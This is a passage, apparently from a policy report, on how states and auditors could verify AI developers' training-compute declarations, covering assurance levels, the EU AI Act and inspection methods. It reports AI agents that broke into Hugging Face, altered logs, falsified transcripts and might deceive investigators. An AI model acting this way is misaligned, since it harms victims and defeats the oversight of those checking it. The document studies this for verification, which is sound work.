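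Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Since companies plan large runs and reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training begins. The first number it receives may therefore be a forecast. The notification should state the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe the estimation method, including any approximations. Developers submit it through an official platform that, according to the Commission, protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions.

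The AI Act allows the Commission to examine developers' records. Without that step, the system would be a well-designed form of pass-through reporting. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may demand the documentation the law requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supplied it.

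The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models and the buildings that house them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the main concern was to stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

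Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. If they all answer, the Commission will hold documents from companies on both sides of the US-Chinese rivalry.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, so the requests are not evidence that the Commission has checked any company's FLOP figure. The requests concern safeguards, which are harder to verify from documents than arithmetic is. An official can confirm that a company has a written policy against theft and that its access logs fit the policy, but has to judge whether the policy would stop a capable thief.

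A company that ignores a request receives another one and then risks a fine. The Commission can punish breaches of the act with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung. These penalties are much heavier than California's. They matter less if nobody has time to read the answers, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* indicates roughly how few people there are to do so. The Commission does not intend to rely on documents indefinitely, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure facilities to test models itself.

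### Greenhouse-gas inventories

Governments have let foreign experts check their figures in a similar way for decades. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, and now under the Paris Agreement, countries submit inventories of their greenhouse-gas emissions, and international teams review them. Governments nominate the experts, who do not review their own country's inventory.

The reviewers receive standard tables and a long report that explains the methods, data sources and assumptions behind the figures. Most of the figures are calculated, because nobody measures the gas at every chimney and exhaust pipe. For coal, a country multiplies the tonnes it burned by an *emission factor*, the amount of carbon dioxide that each tonne releases. The reviewers look for missing categories, sudden jumps between years and emission factors that differ unexpectedly from those of similar countries. A country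 that leaves out a number has to enter a code explaining why. The reviewers also redo some of the calculations and send the government questions. The government can reply with an explanation, more detailed data or a corrected estimate, and it can comment on the draft report before publication. Some teams work entirely from documents, while others travel to the country and question the people who compiled the inventory.

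Countries also calculate the carbon dioxide from fuel in two ways. They add up what power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned, and they separately work out how much fuel the country had from production, imports, exports and changes in stocks. The supply calculation is the better test of completeness because officials start with all the fuel and then account for where it went. The equivalent for AI would start with all the chips that a company obtained. Fuel is easier to check in one respect, because customs officers and trading partners keep their own records of what crosses the border.

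Climate treaties have given reviewers different powers to deal with a bad estimate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for developed countries, a review team that found a gap or a faulty method first asked the government to fix it. If the government did not, the team could calculate a replacement, known as an *adjustment*, using cautious assumptions so that a country could not gain by keeping poor data. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement cannot replace an estimate. They recommend improvements, and the country decides how to make them.

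An adjustment goes further than documentary review of an AI declaration normally would, because the reviewers replace the country's number with their own. But they still work from documents and do not weigh coal at the mine or test the gas leaving a power station. If a national statistics office misses a tenth of the coal, the reviewers may still find all the arithmetic correct. Comparing the two fuel calculations will not expose the error either if both rely on the same faulty statistics.

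### Errors caught and frauds missed

Reading the records is a good way to find mistakes that make two documents inconsistent. Officials can catch a count that includes chips the supplier had not yet delivered, or a total that omits a stage the counting rules require. They may also catch errors the company does not know about. If an AI agent has altered the scheduling log, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did with logs during the Hugging Face break-in, the altered log may no longer match the electricity bills. But officials will find nothing wrong if every record comes from the system the agent altered.

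Lying about claim (a) takes some effort. Suppose the run used 100,000 chips and 5.2 × 10^13 tokens, about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in all, and the company wants to declare half of that. It has to remove 50,000 chips from the invoices and the scheduling log, halve the token count in the researchers' records and forge matching electricity bills. Several departments keep these documents, so more people have to take part, and any of them might reveal the lie. This raises the chance of exposure even if the officials believe every page, and the forged documents would be evidence against the company later.

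The company may be able to deceive the officials about claim (b) without forging anything. If they request only the records of the declared run, it can hand over genuine ones and lie only when they ask about other runs.

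## Limited assurance: nothing found in a restricted check

Officials doing a documentary review can stop at the end of their list, even if nothing on it would have revealed a second run. A checker who gives *limited assurance* is also responsible for deciding which steps the declaration needs, following up anything suspicious and stating a conclusion. This conclusion is guarded, usually "nothing came to our attention", and its value depends heavily on how hard the checker looked.

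### The two definitions side by side

The IAASB defines limited assurance by contrast with reasonable assurance, the level auditors give on a company's annual accounts. It compares the two mainly by *engagement risk*, the risk that the checker gives a clean conclusion on a materially misstated declaration.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk accepted | Acceptable in the circumstances, but greater than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
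| Work done | Restricted by comparison, but planned to give a meaningful level of assurance | Enough to support a positive opinion |
| Form of conclusion | Whether anything came to the checker's attention that suggests a material misstatement | The checker's opinion on the statement |
| Wording for claim (a) | "Nothing came to our attention to indicate that the figure is materially misstated" | "In our opinion, the figure is reasonably stated" |

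ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that practitioners use the same materiality for limited assurance as for reasonable assurance. If an error of ten per cent matters to the reader, it matters at both levels, but a checker giving limited assurance does less work and so is more likely to miss it.

For claim (a), a checker seeking reasonable assurance might work out how much electricity the run should have used each month, compare that with the bills, and ask the power company to confirm them. A checker seeking limited assurance might only use quarterly totals to see whether consumption rose when the run began. For limited assurance, IAASB allows the checker to rely more on questioning staff and checking whether the figures make sense together, and less on testing the company's controls or consulting outside sources. If something looks odd,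 a sensible explanation from an engineer may be enough.

If the answer isn't good enough, the checker has to continue. Suppose the April bill is a third higher than the declared run can explain. Officials following a list of agreed steps would report the difference and leave the reader to interpret it. Under limited assurance, a checker who comes to believe the figure may be materially misstated must gather more evidence until it is clear that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide Sustainability Assurance* (2025) calls this a "deep dive".

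IAASB forbids practitioners to accept a change in the terms without reasonable justification, so a company can't get an easier check halfway through just by asking. Even after a justified change, practitioners may not ignore the evidence they already have.

### A floor and a wide band above it

For limited assurance, the checker must plan to obtain at least a *meaningful* level of assurance, one likely to raise the users' confidence "to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential". The level can be anywhere from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. IAASB sets no minimum list of tests within that range, so one checker could spend a week talking to engineers, another could spend three months with the chip logs, and both could write the same conclusion.

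According to IAASB, the worse the consequences of relying on a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. A rival state that wants a rough idea of how fast training runs are growing might find a week of interviews useful. The same interviews might not be enough if it is deciding whether to hold back its own largest run.

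Limited assurance covers a wide range of assurance levels, so the checker has to describe the work done. A checker who had examined nothing could truthfully write "nothing came to our attention". The IAASB therefore requires every assurance report to include an informative summary of the work, and regards that summary as essential to understanding a limited conclusion. A limited assurance report must also state that the checker did less work than reasonable assurance would require and that the resulting assurance is substantially lower.

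A vague summary such as "We made inquiries and performed analytical procedures" defeats the purpose, because it fits almost any job. A reader learns far more from "we compared the scheduling log for 50,000 chips with three monthly electricity bills and asked two engineers about a gap of six per cent in March". The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows where the summary goes and roughly what it contains, but supplies no wording, because practitioners would copy it and produce boilerplate.

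A detailed summary of the check shows the company which records the checker ignored this time. But if the ministry cuts the summary to keep this secret, the rival state cannot tell where the conclusion falls within the range that limited assurance covers.

AI companies also lack some of what makes restricted checks work well in finance. Auditors commonly give limited assurance on listed companies' half-year accounts, mostly by asking managers questions and comparing the figures with earlier periods. ICAEW says this is justified because the same auditor has usually audited the annual accounts, knows the company's controls and can rely on double-entry bookkeeping. It contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one person worked out on a spreadsheet. The figure in claim (a) is much closer to the carbon footprint, because one engineer multiplies four numbers and there may be no earlier run similar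 enough for comparison. Recalculating the figure from the model's size and training data partly makes up for the missing bookkeeping, but a first check on an AI company would still need to go deeper than a half-year review.

### How much risk is left

Financial auditors often express the remaining risk as a product:

engagement risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk.

The *risk of material misstatement* is the chance that the declaration is materially wrong before the checker arrives. It depends on how error-prone the figure is and how well the company's controls catch errors. *Detection risk* is the chance that the checker's work misses a material misstatement. The checker can directly influence only detection risk.

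Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that claim (b) is false. If the checker wants an engagement risk of 5 per cent, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent. An engagement risk of 20 per cent allows a detection risk of 40 per cent. These percentages are illustrative. The standards set none, and IAASB treats the weighing of risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

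The invented company shows how much checking the two targets require. It says that its chips served customers on the other 91 days. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken up about 58 of those days. The checker picks days at random and asks the customers to confirm what they used. We generously assume that this always exposes a false entry for a chosen day.

- With one day, the chance of missing the hidden run is 33 in 91, or 36 per cent. That meets the 40 per cent limit.
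- With two days, it is 13 per cent.
- With three days, it is between 4 and 5 per cent, which meets the 10 per cent limit.

The stricter target requires only two more days of checking here because a run of this size is hard to hide on a known set of chips. In practice, some customers won't reply and others may collude with the company, so the checker would need a bigger sample.

No sample of days can expose a run on chips that are missing from the register. For such a run, detection risk is close to 100 per cent, so the engagement risk is about as high as the chance that the run exists. The formula also treats detection risk as fixed, but a dishonest company can raise it. If its managers know that the checker will compare quarterly totals, they can make sure that the totals agree.

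### What ISSA 5000 changes

IAASB has since written *ISSA 5000*, a standard for checks on companies' environmental and social reports. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance* (2025) explains that it will then replace ISAE 3000 for that work wherever countries have adopted it. A figure for training compute isn't sustainability information, so ISAE 3000 would remain the natural standard for it, but ISSA 5000 shows how IAASB now separates the two levels.

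The definitions are almost unchanged, according to the text that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants published as *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The main differences lie in what the checker must do before choosing any tests:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where to assess the risk of misstatement | For each disclosure as a whole | For each assertion within a disclosure |
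| How to learn about internal controls | By asking | By asking and by other means |
| The company's monitoring of its controls | Understand the results | Understand the process and judge whether it suits the company |
| Managers who override controls | No special rule | Always treat as a high risk of fraud |

An *assertion* is a claim that a disclosure makes, whether stated or implied. The figure in claim (a) contains several, including that 50,000 chips took part, that they ran for 90 days and that the count leaves out no stage. A checker giving limited assurance could rate the whole figure as moderately risky. A checker giving reasonable assurance would have to assess each assertion, and would probably notice that the utilisation rate is weaker than the rest.

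The new standard, ISSA 5000, requires more work for limited assurance than ISAE 3000 does. Under ISAE 3000, the checker only has to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely and consider how the company prepared its information. ISSA 5000 requires the checker to assess the risks, including fraud, and find out about the company's wider controls. For both limited and reasonable assurance, the checker must also ask staff about known or suspected fraud and investigate any document that may not be authentic.

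The rule on managers who override controls matters most to a rival state, which fears overrides such as an executive telling engineers to leave a run out of the records. A checker giving limited assurance may still test for this, since the IAASB accepts that procedures required only for reasonable assurance can suit some limited assurance engagements. The rival should look in the summary of work to see whether the checker did.

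Accountants in both the United States and China will probably learn this vocabulary. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) listed both countries among those adopting ISSA 5000 or aligning their own rules with it. In the United States, the accountants' professional body did this, not the government.

### Why the European Union stayed with limited assurance

The European Union requires limited assurance on the sustainability reports of companies covered by its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. It had planned to move to reasonable assurance later, but the Omnibus I Directive, an amending law of February 2026, removed that step, according to the auditing website Ciferi.

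Cost is the most likely reason, since the EU presented the Omnibus as a way to reduce the burden of reporting. Limited assurance also suits companies whose records are immature. A company that keeps its emissions data on one person's spreadsheet may not have controls that an auditor can test, and without enough evidence an auditor can't give a positive opinion, however much the company pays. AI companies' records of training compute may be in a similar state when a government first asks for them, so limited assurance would be a sensible place to start. The European experience suggests that states should be wary of a treaty that promises stronger checks later, because the companies that would pay for those checks will have years to argue against them.

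### METR's six days at OpenAI

An outside check on OpenAI in August 2026 shows how restricted such work can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers examine what had happened. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access and its limits in unusual detail.

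They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They read transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

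METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the dates it would cover. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the accuracy of OpenAI's own report on the incident, which the investigators did not see before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth an estimated $400,000.

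Some of the limits came from the evidence. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noted that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and might have misled them on purpose.

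One of their tests would be useful for checking declarations. OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know what the selection left out. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A checker of claim (b) should likewise start from a record of what the chips did and look for each activity in the company's declaration. The investigators' test still relied on OpenAI, which had also supplied the copy of the message board.

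METR gave "preliminary answers" to its seven questions, in phrases such as "our evidence indicates" and "we cannot rule out". This isn't limited assurance as IAASB defines it, because METR did not examine a declaration by OpenAI and conclude whether anything suggested a material misstatement, and it had no agreed criteria for what would count as one. The nearest category is a direct engagement, in which the practitioner measures the subject matter itself, but that also needs criteria and an overall conclusion. This is not a criticism of METR's work, since it did not claim to follow an assurance standard. In some ways it went further than limited assurance requires, because it reported positive findings and explained its methods more fully than most auditors do.

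For such an investigation to give limited assurance, its task would have to change more than its length. OpenAI could have declared, for example, that about 1,200 of its agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR could then have tested those figures against the transcripts and reported whether it found anything to suggest they were materially wrong.

States may often have to settle for a quick, narrow check after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including of why the behaviour arose in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. A rival state unsure whether the attack on its networks is still under way would want those facts first.

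### An honest conclusion on claims (a) and (b)

For the invented company, a checker might write about claim (a):

> We compared the scheduling log with the invoices for 50,000 chips and with the power company's bills. We recalculated the declared figure of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the chips, and again from the size of the model and its training data. We asked three engineers about the differences. We did not test the company's controls or read the chips' activity counters. This is less work than reasonable assurance requires, so the assurance is substantially lower. On this basis, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the figure is wrong by more than ten per cent under the attached counting rules.

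The recalculated figure was 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, so the checker knows that the declared figure is slightly too high. The difference is under three per cent, well below the stated limit of ten per cent, so it doesn't prevent a clean conclusion. The rival needs to see the limit, because a different one could have been chosen.

Claim (b) is harder, because the checker has little evidence about chips outside the register. When practitioners can't obtain enough evidence, IAASB requires them to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. They may also give a conclusion on a narrower subject for which they do have suitable criteria and evidence, provided that readers can see it is narrower. The checker could therefore write:

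> For three days chosen at random from the 91 outside the declared run, we asked customers to confirm their use of the chips. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the chips in the company's register made another run above 10^26 FLOP from January to June. We could not obtain evidence about chips outside the register, and we give no conclusion on whether the company made such a run elsewhere.

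Diplomats will be tempted to leave out the last sentence. Without it, readers could easily mistake a conclusion about one set of chips for a conclusion about the whole company.

If chip makers and cloud companies opened their records to the checker, the last sentence might need to cover only chips the company obtained through someone else.

### Does "nothing found" tell a suspicious reader anything?

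A rival that expects lies may reply that a liar would have prepared for the check, so a clean result is what it would see either way. Whether the rival is right depends on the detection risk. Let r be the probability, in the rival's view, that the declaration is materially wrong before the check, and d the detection risk. If the checker always clears a correct declaration, the probability that a cleared declaration is wrong is

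r × d ÷ (r × d + 1 − r).

| Rival's suspicion before the check | After a clean result, d = 10% | After a clean result, d = 40% | After a clean result, d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 80% | 29% | 62% | 80% |

If the check has a detection risk of 40 per cent and finds nothing, a rival that put the chance of a wrong declaration at 50 per cent should lower it to 29 per cent, a substantial change for a restricted check. A very suspicious rival should also lower its estimate, but would still think the declaration more likely wrong than right.

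The checker's duty to follow up strengthens the negative wording. A checker who saw a worrying gap in April's electricity bill had to pursue it, so a clean conclusion means that no such gap that the checker saw was left unexplained. The company also had to confirm in writing that it had handed over all the relevant information it knew of. An executive who signs a false confirmation creates evidence for a later prosecution, wherever the law provides for one.

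The objection holds for a hidden site. The check would come out clean whether or not the run took place there, so the rival should be exactly as suspicious afterwards as before. A company that wants to hide a run, and can get chips outside the register, will use such a site. Limited assurance on the registered chips would then make cheating more expensive, because the company needs a second site, but it would not reveal whether any company had cheated.

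The table also assumes that the checker reports honestly. If the rival believes the checker would have cleared the company whatever the records showed, the rival should use the last column, even for claim (a).

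## Independently verified attestation: a positive conclusion on outside evidence

With enough evidence, a checker could drop the guarded wording of limited assurance. The report on claim (a) might then read: "In our opinion, the declared run used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, to within ten per cent. We counted the chips, metered their power and repeated parts of the training ourselves."

Such a report would meet the three conditions for independently verified attestation: a positive conclusion, a checker independent of the company, and evidence largely outside the company's control.

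The last condition is the hardest to meet. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance on a company's annual accounts meets the first two, but works mostly from the company's own books. Whether evidence counts as outside evidence depends on who could have changed it. A power meter inside the company's data centre qualifies if inspectors installed, sealed and read it, but a spreadsheet on an inspector's laptop does not if the company supplied the numbers.

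The word "attestation" does not guarantee any of these three conditions. In the audit standards, it means only that someone other than the checker made the measurement. A company could therefore hire an accountant for two weeks of limited assurance work and truthfully announce an "independent attestation" of its training compute. Inspectors who measured the compute themselves might meet all three conditions without using the word. A receiving state should ignore the label and ask what the checker concluded, who the checker was and where the evidence came from.

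### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale designed for AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security practices can justify. That subject is much broader than one FLOP figure, but it includes training records and computing hardware.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
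|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed runs; any intentional concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing, staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
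| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and detailed computing records; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised chips or monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that the designers did not foresee | Possibly late 2027 |

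The last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, which is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Even $5 million a year is one per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which California treats a developer as large. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The two lower levels are better at finding errors than deception. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they spend months gathering evidence directly, and repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. But they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Neither level can support claim (b), because an undisclosed training run could go undetected at both.

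An AAL-3 audit could support claim (b). In one sample conclusion for that level, which nearly matches the claim, the auditors can see all major training runs, and their accounting of the company's computing confirms that no undisclosed run exceeded the agreed threshold. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party, who expects the company to exploit every opening, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

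They call only AAL-4 "treaty-grade", and think it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Several unconnected audit teams would check the same company. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and staff could earn a bounty for revealing computing the company had left out of its records. Accountants have no established definition of such a level, so the idea comes partly from arms control.

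On the scale used for declarations, AAL-1 does not qualify as independently verified attestation because the auditors rely on the company's word. AAL-2 probably does not qualify either, since the логs and computing records that its auditors sample come from the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would both qualify, so two declarations could each carry an independently verified attestation but differ in how well they guard against determined deception.

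An audit can also mislead readers when the company is honest. Its findings may be accurate for the model it examined but not for the whole company, which may run an internal model with far weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". It is a form of the completeness problem in which the audit misses a neglected model rather than a hidden run.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

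AI companies began to give outsiders more access in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a team from METR access like an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers and some, including information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The same arrangement would suit claim (a) if someone asked the evaluators to check it.

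OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to assurance. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good answers. METR would need the accounting of computing power that is part of AAL-3 to confirm that no larger run exists.

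The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Judged by access alone, the arrangements at both companies look like AAL-2 or a little better. Their announced subjects are model behaviour and the strength of safeguards, so they do not yet test how to verify a compute figure.

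Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should set out to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and publish the result. This would bring this work closer to attestation, because the evaluator would have a declaration to reach a conclusion about. METR had no such declaration in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

What an outside checker can verify also depends on when they arrive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face problem because it arose much earlier in development. Checking training compute presents the same difficulty, since a checker who arrives in July to examine a run that ended in April can see only what the company kept.

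### Measuring the declared run

To gather outside evidence for claim (a), inspectors would have to be in place before the run began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe many of the methods inspectors could use. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, which separates declared from undeclared computing, covers many of the same methods in more technical detail.

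The inspectors would start by counting the chips in the data centre and installing cameras so that nobody could move chips in or out unseen. Officials doing a documentary review could calculate from the invoices that the run did not exceed 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the inspectors would base that ceiling on their physical count instead.

They would then meter the power. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when working. The 50,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts and use about 150 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If the meter showed half of that, many of the chips must have been idle. But power consumption is only a rough measure of how hard the chips worked, and gives little information about what they were working on. Predicting a training job's power draw and maximum utilisation from a description of the job is one of the unsolved problems that Baker and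 colleagues list.

To connect the electricity with a particular model, the company would have to commit itself during training. Engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*. For each one, the company could calculate a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file, and give it to the inspectors at once. Changing even one number in the file would produce a different hash, so the company could not substitute another checkpoint later without being caught. The series of hashes held by the inspectors would be a simple tamper-evident log. The inspectors would learn nothing about the model from the hashes themselves.

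The inspectors could then repeat parts of the run. Suppose the checkpoints divide it into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspectors pick ten at random. For each, the company supplies the starting checkpoint, the training data and the code. The inspectors repeat the training on a separate group of chips and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the declared data and code did turn one checkpoint into the next, and the inspectors know how many operations that took. Ten stretches are one per cent of the run, so 5,000 chips could repeat them in about nine days.

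A company that had used twice as much data as it declared would have trouble passing this test, because training on the declared data would not turn one checkpoint into the next. If it had falsified only one stretch in ten, a sample of ten would miss every false one about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of thirty about 4 per cent of the time. It could also put all of the undeclared training into a single stretch, which a random sample would probably miss. But if the same chips did the work, the next hash would arrive about three months late. The inspectors should also confirm that the first checkpoint contains only random numbers, as an untrained model does. Otherwise the company may have done part of the training before the declared start.

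Repeating the training exposes the company's most valuable secrets, so the separate chips must be somewhere both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". One remedy is to run the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only approved programs and reveals only the result. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data, tried a related technique with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

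The comparison is also inexact. Chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical. A company could try to exploit that margin, or could write code and data that pass the test while concealing what the run was for. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as another open problem.

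### Looking for the other run

Some of the same methods help with claim (b). If the company says its chips served customers on the other 91 days, inspectors could repeat a sample of that work too. They could also make a second training run impractical by limiting the network.

Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. For a model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange is two terabytes. Chips that answer customers' questions send out only text, at a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If the outside connection carried one megabyte per second, a group could send out about 250,000 tokens per second, but a full exchange of corrections would take 23 days.

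This method needs only small changes to existing technology, and the inspectors never have to see the company's code. It would suit a text service better than one that sends video. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the inspectors would have to keep revising the limit. In the invented company, the limit would apply only outside the declared run, and the inspectors would have to control when it was lifted.

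Alternatively, the connections between chips could stay fast, and devices examined and approved by both sides would intercept the data passing through them and look for discrepancies with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing chips, but that the strongest would need new hardware. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from such data that a group of chips did only the declared work.

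Inspectors could not safely ignore small data centres. Ten sites of 5,000 chips would have as many chips between them as the invented company, and they could make the same second run if they could train together as efficiently as the company's chips do.

All of this concerns chips that the inspectors know about. For the hidden site, which limited assurance could not detect at all, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. They would record each new chip, follow it to its data centre and use cameras to check that it stays there. They would also have to find the chips already sold, starting with what governments and companies report.

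Future chips might report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device nearby could answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. This method therefore needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

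People are another source of evidence. A hidden site with 50,000 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. Inspectors would choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Baker and colleagues treat interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as three of six largely independent layers of verification, and consider them the quickest to introduce. How well these three work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. In an authoritarian state, a witness may also need protection from the government. National intelligence is also hard for third parties to verify.

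| Method | What it could establish | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips are at a known site | Access to the buildings |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Either claim, if someone talks | Protection for witnesses |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That chips at a known site made no large run | Small changes to existing technology; physical access |
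| Power sensors | How hard the chips at a known site worked | Suitable sensors; better models of what each job should draw |
| Repeating samples of the work | What the chips did | Chips that both sides trust; tests for deceptive code |
| A sealed processor beside each chip | Whether the chip did the declared work | Under two years of design and testing for one version, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
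| Chips that report their location or log their work | Where chips are, and what they did | More secure chips; probably the replacement of many old ones |

Using several methods together would help. If three of them each had a 40 per cent chance of missing a hidden run, and failed independently, the chance that all three missed it would be about 6 per cent. They would not fail independently if one senior official could delay the inspectors at the gate, coach the witnesses and arrange for a false power reading.

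Scher and Thiergart, the more optimistic, think states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology, although most of the methods they describe need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the chip-based methods and outside sensors until research makes substantial progress. The difference is partly about how much intrusion governments would accept. If both governments admitted inspectors before the run began, a checker today could probably reach a positive conclusion on claim (a) that ruled out carelessness and ordinary lies. A positive conclusion on claim (b) would have to wait until somebody tracks the chips.

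### What happened when Gujarat changed who hired the auditor

Good instruments help little if the person reading them wants to please the company. The strongest evidence for this comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for false reports, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a plant could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

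It worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

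With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

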